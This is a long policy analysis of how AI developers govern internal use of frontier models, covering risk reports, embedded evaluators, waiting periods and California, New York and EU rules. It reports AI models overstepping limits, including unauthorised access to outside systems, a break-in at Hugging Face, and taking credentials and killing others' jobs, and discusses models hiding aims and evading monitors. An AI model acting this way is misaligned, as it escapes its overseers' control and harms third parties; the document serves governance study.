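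The public would learn less from OpenAI's documentation than from Anthropic's reports. According to 卜, OpenAI would give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the safety documentation, and publish its findings after serious incidents. Anthropic publishes most of its reasoning but doesn't commit to waiting for it before going ahead. A developer could hold up the work until the reviewers approve the safety argument, then publish the argument with limited redactions.

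### When models help to produce the evidence

Anthropic already uses its models to gather much of the evidence about its models. For the Opus 4.6 report, it gave Opus 4.5 extensive information about each reinforcement learning environment and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the environment was to encourage power-seeking. No environment scored above 18, though the rating failed to run for a few. Automated auditors conducted many of the behavioural tests, and the August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

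Using an older model to review a newer one's training is hard to avoid, since people can't read millions of transcripts, but it creates a problem for the argument from experience. Opus 4.5's good behavior in use is more reassuring the more closely Opus 4.6 resembles it, but that resemblance also makes Opus 4.5 a less independent judge. If the two models share a hidden aim, Opus 4.5 may overlook it in Opus 4.6's training.

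In its policy, Anthropic recognises the danger. It recommends that, once AI research is largely automated, developers analyse threats from AI to a very high standard of evidence and consider whether models have manipulated much of that evidence. The policy doesn't explain how to do that.

People could test a reviewing model by planting known examples of sabotage among the transcripts it reviews. If the model found all of 100 planted examples, they could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of similar cases, because a model that missed 3% would find all 100 only about 5% of the time (0.97^100). A model that recognised the planted examples could still report those and ignore the real ones, so developers would also need to use reviewing models from a different family and have people read a random sample of the transcripts.

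Training can also weaken the evidence even if the model doesn't intend it. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning, which makes such reasoning weaker evidence of harmless aims. Anthropic's safety argument for Opus 4.6 relied partly on not directly rewarding models for making their reasoning look a particular way. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists exposing chain-of-thought reasoning to "grading pressure" among the practices it discusses from the August report.

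### How strong an argument has to be

Neither company says how good an argument must be. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" and rates risks in words. Its rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" without triggering any new duty, because the policy attaches no duties to either rating. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would ultimately prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

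Older industries have firmer standards. Aviation authorities, for example, generally expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such rates because they know how parts fail and have long records of failures. Nobody has a comparable record for models that hide their aims, and each new generation may behave differently. OpenAI gives this as the reason safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

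A number like "one in a million" would therefore be more precise than anyone can justify. Developers could still state in advance which findings would invalidate their argument. Anthropic might decide, for instance, that agents lose permission to edit training code if a model succeeds at more than half of the covert tasks in SHADE-Arena, or if reviewers miss more than 5% of planted sabotage. The exact figures would be somewhat arbitrary, but a company that had published them could not quietly lower its standard after an inconvenient result.

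### Assessors inside the company

At Anthropic, staff draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it afterwards. They must approve it only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those other developers create anyway.

A developer can report honestly and still be wrong about its own safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. After discovering the gap, Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had reached in February. Its February reasoning may have been sound, but it had wrongly assumed that a safeguard was working everywhere.

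Anthropic's record of Opus 4.6's behaviour was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of the model gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, a few weeks before the sabotage report. The company discovered this only in August. It had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the open internet. The incident is therefore poor evidence that the model had a hidden aim, but better evidence that Anthropic could not see everything the model had done.

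An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the incident. Staff came across the relevant transcripts while collecting material for METR, so preparing for outside review improved the evidence before METR read any of it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

A reviewer who saw only the written argument would probably have missed both problems. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or blocked its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. A review based only on a written report can reveal gaps in the reasoning, but it can't establish whether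 a filter was switched on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues more generally that even the best outside assessments of AI developers lack features that are standard in established industries.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a group led by GovAI researchers proposes giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The evaluators would usually work in the developer's offices and would examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and the models' alignment. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

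Two pilots suggest that this is feasible but that much depends on access. In March, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave substantial analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Embedded assessors therefore still face the problem of relying on evidence that models help to produce.

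Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. These terms would be a clear improvement on those of the misalignment review. Continuous assessment would also suit internal use better than a fixed cycle of reports, because an evaluator already on site could examine a new model in its first week.

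Developers worry about trade secrets, legal trouble and the time their staff would lose. Supervising and vetting evaluators, and making them wait before joining a competitor, would reduce the risk to trade secrets, and standard contracts would save some time. The companies apparently consider the drawbacks acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, Altman has promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI, and OpenAI's first assessments began in November.

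It is harder for evaluators to be independent when they need the developer's permission for access. An organisation that publishes a damaging report may fear that the developer will choose someone else next time. It would help to agree access and publication rights in advance, use more than one organisation, and fund the work from a source the developer doesn't control.

The proposal also leaves the decision about use with the company. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, Charnock and colleagues would add a government body for particularly serious cases that other channels had failed to resolve. An assessor who found that some research agents had no working monitor could report it the same day, but Anthropic's current policy would let staff keep using those agents while the board considered what to do.

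## Proposals that start the duty when training ends

Anthropic's rules let staff use a new model before the company publishes anything about it. A stricter rule would require every model to meet the standard for external deployment as soon as its training ends, even if the developer doesn't plan to release it. The developer would have to finish its tests, filters and security measures by then, or block access to the model until it had.

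### Who has argued for it

This rule combines several people's ideas and is not any one organisation's policy. METR argued for this early start in January 2025, when it criticised the habit of treating undeployed models as completely safe. Three months later, Stix and colleagues asked developers to write a system card, the report that normally accompanies a release, before using a model internally. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a plan in which staff retrain a model until it appears well aligned. The same judgement then determines when staff roll it out "in earnest" for both internal research and external use.

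Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026) went further, proposing that developers be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal research. Brinton wants the public to be able to see the models that are speeding up AI development. Brinton calculates that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored on average about 5 points higher than its best public one on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

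Brinton's rule requires an actual release, whereas the end-of-training rule only requires that the developer could safely release the model. The end-of-training rule seems better. Under Brinton's rule, Anthropic would have had to either keep Claude Mythos Preview out of research or release it to everyone despite its hacking skills, and a company racing its competitors might well choose release. But outsiders can't easily check whether an unreleased model is safe to release, because only the developer and its chosen testers can try to get round its filters, while thousands of strangers try this on a public model.

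### One date and one standard

If safeguards are due at release, a developer can postpone them by postponing the release. The developer then faces the fewest safeguard requirements while nobody outside can see the model. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that many well-meant policies widen the gap between internal and public models. For example, the US government restricted the public release of GPT-5.6. Making developers liable for substantial harm could have the same effect, because a model used only inside the company does little direct harm that outsiders could sue over.

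Starting the duty when training ends removes the incentive to keep a model internal to avoid paying for safeguards. The developer must pay for them either way, and may release the model sooner to earn back the cost. The rule is also simple to explain, and engineers would work towards one date and one list of requirements.

However, the standard for external deployment often doesn't suit internal use. OpenAI's framework has no specific safeguards for externally deploying a model that is High only in self-improvement, so applying that standard when training ends would add nothing for the kind of model most likely to do the company's research. Google DeepMind's framework would work better because it requires a safety case for models past its research thresholds before external or high-risk internal deployment.

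Helpful-only models also complicate these proposals, because testers need them but they could never meet a standard for public release. A workable rule has to exempt such testing, and the exemption should cover only a few named people in a secure setting. Otherwise a company could call all its staff "testers" and keep using the unfiltered version.

### When training ends

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In post-training, further training shapes its behaviour and teaches it to carry out longer tasks. Staff save checkpoints along the way and may use some for real work.

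Post-training has no natural end, so it is over when the company decides it is satisfied. Under the plan from Anthropic's researchers, for example, staff who find signs of misalignment look for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. A company that wanted to delay its duties could keep a small training run going while its staff used a recent checkpoint.

The rule could also take effect too late even if a developer acts in good faith. For Mythos Preview, for example, the only review that Anthropic's system card records before widespread internal use is the 24-hour review of an early version. Anthropic announced the final version six weeks later. If training ended with that version, an end-of-training rule would have taken effect after nearly all the severe incidents.

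A duty that starts when training ends is hard to apply after release because training starts again. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra within months. If every update counts as a new model, a developer has to repeat the whole process even for small corrections, including fixes to safety flaws. If no updates count, a developer could get a modest model through the process once and then turn it into a much stronger one.

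A better definition would treat a checkpoint as finished once someone uses it for anything other than training or testing it. The developer could then keep training without postponing the duty. But this would tie the duty to each checkpoint's first internal use rather than to the end of training.

### Four possible starting points

| Starting point | Dangers it comes early enough for | How a developer could put it off |
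|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint during training | Theft, escapes during training or tests, use of early versions | Save or test fewer checkpoints |
| End of training | Theft and internal use of the finished model | Keep training |
| First internal use | Misuse by staff, sabotage by agents at work | Call the use testing |
| Release | Misuse by customers | Keep the model inside the company |

The advantage of starting the duty when training ends, rather than at first internal use, is that it covers a finished model that nobody uses. A company might put a model it finds alarming into storage, where someone could still steal it. But a stored model needs security, not filters. A rule that required security during training and the other safeguards before first use would cover the same dangers without defining when training ends.

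Applying the whole external standard to every checkpoint would be wasteful, because a developer may save a great many checkpoints and will never use most of them. Containment and monitoring would not be wasteful, because they protect against whatever the model does during training, and the developer can leave them running from one checkpoint to the next.

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a law whose duties would start at different points. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for it: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. According to passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), developers would assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model and each time they deployed one internally.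 The government could block either step. Amodei's speed limit depends on when training ends, unlike these two assessments.

### Three waiting periods

Some proposals set a minimum time between a model's training and its use. On 5 August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggested that only models trained at least nine months earlier be allowed to do AI research or assist with it (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). In early December 2026, this rule would have allowed research with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but not with any version of Astra. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues called their ideas tentative and said they had spent most of a week on them.

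On 11 November, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a more detailed plan, with a separate wait for each checkpoint. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights. For the next 10 days, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Any change to the weights produces a different hash, so the auditor could later check that the model in use matches the one sent. The wait might eventually rise to 90 days, because problems in more capable models take longer to find, especially those that involve large groups of agents, long tasks or memory.

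Amodei's proposal of 30 November covers fewer activities. It would bar developers from using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than Amodei recommended and attributes the gap to investors' pressure on AI companies to keep up. Amodei has said Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

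| | Lifland and colleagues | annawang | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Nine months | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | 60 to 90 days at first (Anthropic alone: 14) |
| Start | When the developer trained the model | When the auditor receives the hash | After training |
| Blocks | AI research with the model | All internal use beyond safety testing | Using the model to make future frontier models more capable |
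| Permits | Other work | Safety testing and further training of the same weights | Other work, including safety research |
| Exempts | Nobody, in the wording annawang quotes | Models below a minimum ability or not substantially better than the last to finish a wait; one named checkpoint in an emergency | Models without significantly greater capabilities |

The proposals differ in what they block, and the difference matters. Early versions of Mythos Preview took login credentials and shut down other people's evaluation jobs. Anthropic's 14-day wait would not necessarily have prevented either, because an agent can do such things during work the wait allows, such as tidying up a server or helping a safety team. annawang's rule would have blocked that work too until the wait was over. But Amodei's version lets staff try a new model on ordinary tasks before it does capability research, and some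 faults emerge only in varied daily use.

Amodei's version also requires someone to decide what counts as capability research. Amodei describes AI's help with AI development as a spectrum, from writing code that filters data to building a successor model alone. During the wait, an engineer might ask the new model to fix a bug in the software that prepares training data, which is a routine repair but also helps the next model. annawang's line between safety testing and everything else is easier to check, but it blocks a lot of harmless work.

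Both shorter waits are brief by the standards of outside testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods. That is about 28 calendar days, or twice Anthropic's wait. Ten days is still a large improvement on the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

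A fixed wait doesn't guarantee that the model is safe at the end. If a checkpoint failed its tests on day nine, annawang's rule alone would let staff start using it after day 10. The wait therefore works best as a minimum, combined with a requirement that the model pass its tests. Amodei's proposed law would include both, since the government could block an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.

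### What a wait costs

Suppose the best model's usefulness for research doubles every 90 days, roughly the rate at which TasteVal found models improving at choosing experiments. If a company must wait *W* days before using each new model, its researchers always work with a model that is *W* days behind the newest one and 2^(−*W*/90) times as useful.

The calculation assumes that models improve a little every day. In practice they improve in jumps, so the last column below assumes a new model every 90 days, each twice as useful as the one before. With a 60-day wait, researchers spend 60 of every 90 days with a model half as useful as the newest and the other 30 with the newest, so on average they have 67% of the newest model's usefulness.

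| Wait | Usefulness left, steady improvement | Usefulness left, a new model every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 93% | 94% |
| 14 days | 90% | 92% |
| 28 days | 81% | 84% |
| 60 days | 63% | 67% |
| 90 days | 50% | 50% |
| 270 days | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A company that waited four weeks, long enough for most of the tests envisaged in the European code, would lose about a fifth of its best model's usefulness for research. It would lose about a tenth if it waited Anthropic's 14 days. These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. If usefulness doubled every 45 days, a 60-day wait would leave the model with only 40% of its usefulness.

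Losing half of a model's usefulness doesn't halve the pace of research, because people still do part of the work and experiments need computing power that a better model can't replace. If algorithmic progress grows with the square root of research labour, as in Cotra's simple case, halving all research labour would slow progress only to about 71% of its former pace. The formula also leaves out how delays build up, since slower research this month means a weaker model next month, which slows later research.

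Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated these effects in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate when superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would arrive. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were only two to three times as long as the waits because researchers kept working with the last approved model, which was only slightly worse.

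Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reports similar results for two earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland describes these as middle estimates from wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Both sets of results come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

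Amodei had earlier written that pacing that gained "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. If delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, Gould and Bostock's figures imply that gaining one year would require a wait of about 174 days (60 × 365/126). That is about twice the longest wait in Amodei's opening range, though the agency in the proposal could extend the wait that far.

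Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Assuming that six more generations of Claude would lead to a model nobody can stop, and that no progress happens during the waits, Häggström calculates that the company would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is lower, at 37 days, because research never stops in their model. Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees from competitors, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally.

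Häggström is right that 14 days would do little to slow AI down. As a safeguard on internal use, the wait has the more modest purpose of giving staff time to find faults before a model works on its successor, so its value depends on how they use that time. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the true figure may be slightly higher. But a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive doesn't measure the security benefit of the delay. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during that time, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

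For anyone who mainly wants to slow progress, limiting computing power is probably more effective. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers disclose how they divide their computing power, have an auditor verify the figures, and spend no more than 15% on capabilities research. They roughly estimate a delay of one year if this starts in January 2027, which they expect to be insufficient without a more lasting policy. A cap avoids the problem of deciding when training ends, but it doesn't keep an untested model away from the company's training code.

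### Training risks, early access and relabelled checkpoints

A rule that starts when training ends misses what happens before then. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 12 October, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The break-in at Hugging Face, during a test, was an example. The institute offers its expertise to help developers agree on best practice, which could later inform formal standards, but it does not want to impose requirements on them. Its statement is therefore good support for controls during training, but it does not endorse any particular trigger.

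Supporters of a later trigger can reply that the full external standard makes little sense for a model that is still changing. During training, a developer mainly needs secure sandboxes, monitoring and a way to stop the run, as in OpenAI's rules for its research stage. These measures can begin with training, while filters and a full argument about internal use can wait until someone wants to use the model. annawang considered making the wait block further training too, but rejected this because developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing, and because ideas for better algorithms would accumulate during the pause and then take effect all at once.

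Safety researchers have good reason to want new models early, because they can't study a model's faults without using it. annawang's exemption covers testing but may not cover other safety research. A team that wanted the new model's help to build a better monitor would probably have to wait. A 10-day wait would be a nuisance, but a 90-day wait would leave the team trying to monitor the newest model with tools built with an older one. Amodei's version avoids this problem by blocking only capability research, though a lot of work counts as both safety and capability research. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves safety and also makes the model more useful.

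It would be reasonable to let a named safety team use the model for any safety work in a sealed environment and make everyone else wait. The auditor could keep a list of the team's projects, so that there would at least be a record if a capability project were relabeled as safety work. In an emergency, annawang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early to respond to a specific incident, such as another model causing harm that the new one could stop. The body that sets the rules would then confirm or revoke the decision.

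Developers might also try to avoid the wait by calling a much stronger model a minor update, or by dividing one large improvement into many small ones. Under annawang's rule, the whole model family is covered once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so small updates count cumulatively. If "substantially" meant 5 points on some index and each update added 2, the third update would trigger the rule because it would be 6 points above the last model that had waited. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, although annawang does not specify its size.

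The developer could still test the new model badly and report too small an improvement. A hash would not prevent this, because it identifies only the weights, and the software around them made a large difference to GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A company could file a hash, complete the wait with a simple setup, and then add better memory and a thousand cooperating agents without starting a new wait. The auditor would need the hash and a description of the tools and permissions, and a large change to the tools or permissions should restart the wait.

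## Laws that require a plan for internal use

The three legal texts that deal most directly with internal use are a California law, a New York law and a European Union code of practice. They mainly require a developer to plan how it will manage the risks and to report on them to a government agency. Unlike Amodei's proposed legislation, none of them makes a developer wait before its staff use a new model.

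### California's plan and quarterly summary

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

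Such a company must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and how it secures unreleased weights against both insiders and outsiders.

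The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and tells the office about. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

This duty is weaker than it looks, partly because a company that assesses internal risk once a year arguably has only one assessment a year to summarise. The law requires the office to review reports of serious incidents, but not the summaries. From 2027 the office must also publish an anonymised annual report on incidents, which doesn't have to cover internal use in general.

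The public learns even less about a model that a company uses only internally. SB 53 requires a public report on a new model when the developer "deploys" it, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. An earlier version of the bill included risk assessments for internally used models, but legislators removed them, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

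Claude Mythos Preview shows how slow a quarterly schedule can be. If Anthropic had sent a summary on 23 February 2026, the day before its staff got the model, the next would have been due on 23 May, more than six weeks after the company announced the model publicly.

### New York's stricter deadlines

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same companies as California's law and uses almost the same words about internal use. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required frameworks identical, but their wording differs slightly. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. A regulator could cite the phrase "in detail" to reject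 a vague plan.

The summaries go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, according to another legal summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company needs the office's agreement to send them less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to give notice. The New York office may share the summaries with other parts of government. Its annual reports, which start in 2028, may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of these models.

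| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk |
| Plan for internal use | Required | Required, "in detail" | Part of a wider safety framework |
| Report on internal use | Summary of any assessment | The same | Description of past and expected use, in a report on each model |
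| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| How often | Three months, or the company's own schedule | Three months, or a schedule the office accepts | Before a model goes on the market, then after important changes |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |

New York's law exempts academic research at its accredited universities and a state-backed research consortium. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, which could matter for models built for the military. Neither state counts lawful federal government activity as a source of catastrophic risk.

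### Does the EU's law reach a model that nobody sells?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's safety and security chapter is for companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models.

As written, the Code goes further than either state law. It defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. Signatories promise to keep developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must also protect against theft and sabotage by the model, and consider whether it can automate AI research. Their report to the European AI Office must describe how they have used the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Such use is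 close to what Apollo Research calls privileged application.

But the Code exists to help companies comply with the AI Act, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model used only by the company that made it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides.

The case for coverage starts with the Act's scope, which includes anyone who puts an AI system "into service" in the EU. The Act defines that phrase to include supplying a system "for own use", so a San Francisco developer that gave its Dublin staff an internal coding agent would seem to be covered. The Act also applies to anyone who places a system or model on the EU market, which includes supplying it free of charge for use "in the course of a commercial activity". Commercial activity has a broad meaning in other EU product rules, one of which includes use in a company's own business.

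The argument that internal use is exempt rests on two exceptions for research. The first covers AI developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. An AI company could argue that the first exception covers a model that only does AI research, and that the second covers anything its staff do before a release.

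Pistillo concludes that the two sets of provisions can be compatible. The Act could cover internal use unless the company built and used the model solely for scientific research, but it probably would not cover testing before internal use. On this reading, the Act would cover a general model that also helps the legal department but might not cover a specialised model that only improves its successor, even though covering the specialised model matters more for safety. A court could avoid this result by deciding that research for a commercial product is not "scientific", but the question is open.

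Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, excludes a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps to build a later commercial model is arguably essential to a product, so this exclusion may not help the developer much.

The dispute matters less for models that a company eventually sells, because the Act's duties then apply to the model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main pretraining run. It matters most for models that are never released. Anthropic's Model 2, which was unreleased when the company described it in August, would be an example if it never comes out.

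### The developer still chooses the standard

All three texts leave the most important decisions to the developer. California and New York require a company to define capability thresholds, but the company can choose any thresholds and any safeguards. Delaney and colleagues note that neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan. The EU Code sets out more of the process, but the signatory still decides which risks are "acceptable". A company could therefore publish and fully comply with a plan that lets every employee use a new model on its first day.

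Existing plans suggest that this freedom matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important actions, which would make it hard for a prosecutor to prove that a company had broken its promises. Their safeguards against loss of control were often only research directions.

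The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the broader objection that transparency alone is insufficient, though it acknowledges that the law makes developers legally accountable for their own commitments. This accountability is an improvement, because before 2026 a company that ignored its safety framework risked only embarrassment. But it also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, since they can be held only to what they promised.

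The fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for each violation after the first.

Training compute looks like a poor guide to which models need a plan. Both states define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Kaplan wrote in December that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan may have counted differently, but if the figures are comparable, most of the 2026 models aren't "frontier models" in either state, and Anthropic has no legal duty to assess what they do internally. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth as many. California's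 Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the state's definition.

The second is the definition of a "critical safety incident". Most kinds require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, calls this a mistake. The gap came from a change, listed in the Assembly's analysis, that limited some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm. New York's 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped, because the state copied the definition.

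### Two documents at each company

Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded to these laws with a compliance document separate from their voluntary policy. Anthropic was the first large developer to do so, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers sabotage, loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks, and sorts models into tiers for each risk. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that may go beyond the law or differ from it.

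Anthropic's most specific promises about internal models are in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. For example, the company promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. California can fine Anthropic for breaking its compliance framework, but probably not for breaking the voluntary policy. The state's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk covers both documents.

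The arrangement has some merit. If every ambitious promise could lead to a fine, Anthropic would probably make fewer of them, and its public Risk Reports might shrink to what the law requires. But Anthropic also praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies can't quietly abandon their commitments, which the law does only in a narrow sense. Two months later, the company openly rewrote its voluntary policy and made its pledges to pause more conditional. It could also weaken the framework the law requires, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

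OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies to models that are available outside the company. It covers internal use only "in some cases", which it doesn't list, and only for the risk that a model gets round oversight. This is narrower than SB 53, which mentions getting round oversight as one example of the risks from internal use. An employee who used a helpful-only model to plan an attack would also create a catastrophic risk from internal use, but the framework's sentence on internal use doesn't cover that risk.

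The Preparedness Framework sets out internal safeguards against misalignment at the High threshold in cybersecurity, and rules for development at the Critical threshold. The legal document contains neither, and provides only that OpenAI may approve a model for internal use, "where applicable", if the remaining risk is acceptable.

The legal document is better in one respect, because it treats loss of control as a separate category with three tiers. A model reaches the second tier when it does long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought. It reaches the third when monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. This tier is very close to the level Google DeepMind dropped from its framework in April. But OpenAI attaches no particular safeguards to the tiers and calls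 them exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the EU Code and SB 53, shows how a developer could comply with the same laws in far more detail. A company using it would run quick tests each time effective compute doubled and after each phase of post-training. It would test again before giving a model to new teams, before giving it new tools, and before using it for significant internal operations. Testing at these points would catch the gradual expansion that a single test before release misses. METR doesn't present the template as good enough to make the risks acceptable, which suggests that the laws demand little.

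### What a useful report would contain

The laws don't specify what a summary should contain, so two groups of researchers have tried to. The guide by Delaney and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is meant to produce a report that would satisfy all three texts. It applies three factors from criminal investigation to both a misbehaving model and a malicious employee.

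| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts on its own | Skill at research, hacking and hiding its reasoning | Behaviour when it seems unobserved; cheating in training; past misbehaviour | Its permissions; the monitors; results of attacks on them |
| An insider misuses or steals it | How much more it helps than public models | Staff vetting; past security violations | Who has access; logging; defences against manipulation of staff |

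A company can argue that its model is safe by showing that it lacks the means, opportunity or motive to cause harm. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from a lack of means to fail first, as models improve. Arguments from a lack of opportunity hold only while the company's controls work, so the company has to keep testing those controls by attacking them. In the long run, they expect safety arguments to depend mostly on motive, which is the hardest of the three to measure. Training accidents can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. The guide cites at least two cases in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own chains of thought, affecting Mythos Preview and two other models.

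Under the guide, a company would have to report on any internal system riskier than its riskiest public one, however much compute it took to train. If a new model significantly undermined the previous safety case, the company would have 14 days to send a new one. Counted from the first day of staff access, the deadline for Mythos Preview would have been 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. Quarterly reports would still be required, to cover small changes that add up. The company would send regulators the section on insiders in a confidential annex, because publishing details of the controls would help anyone trying to get round them.

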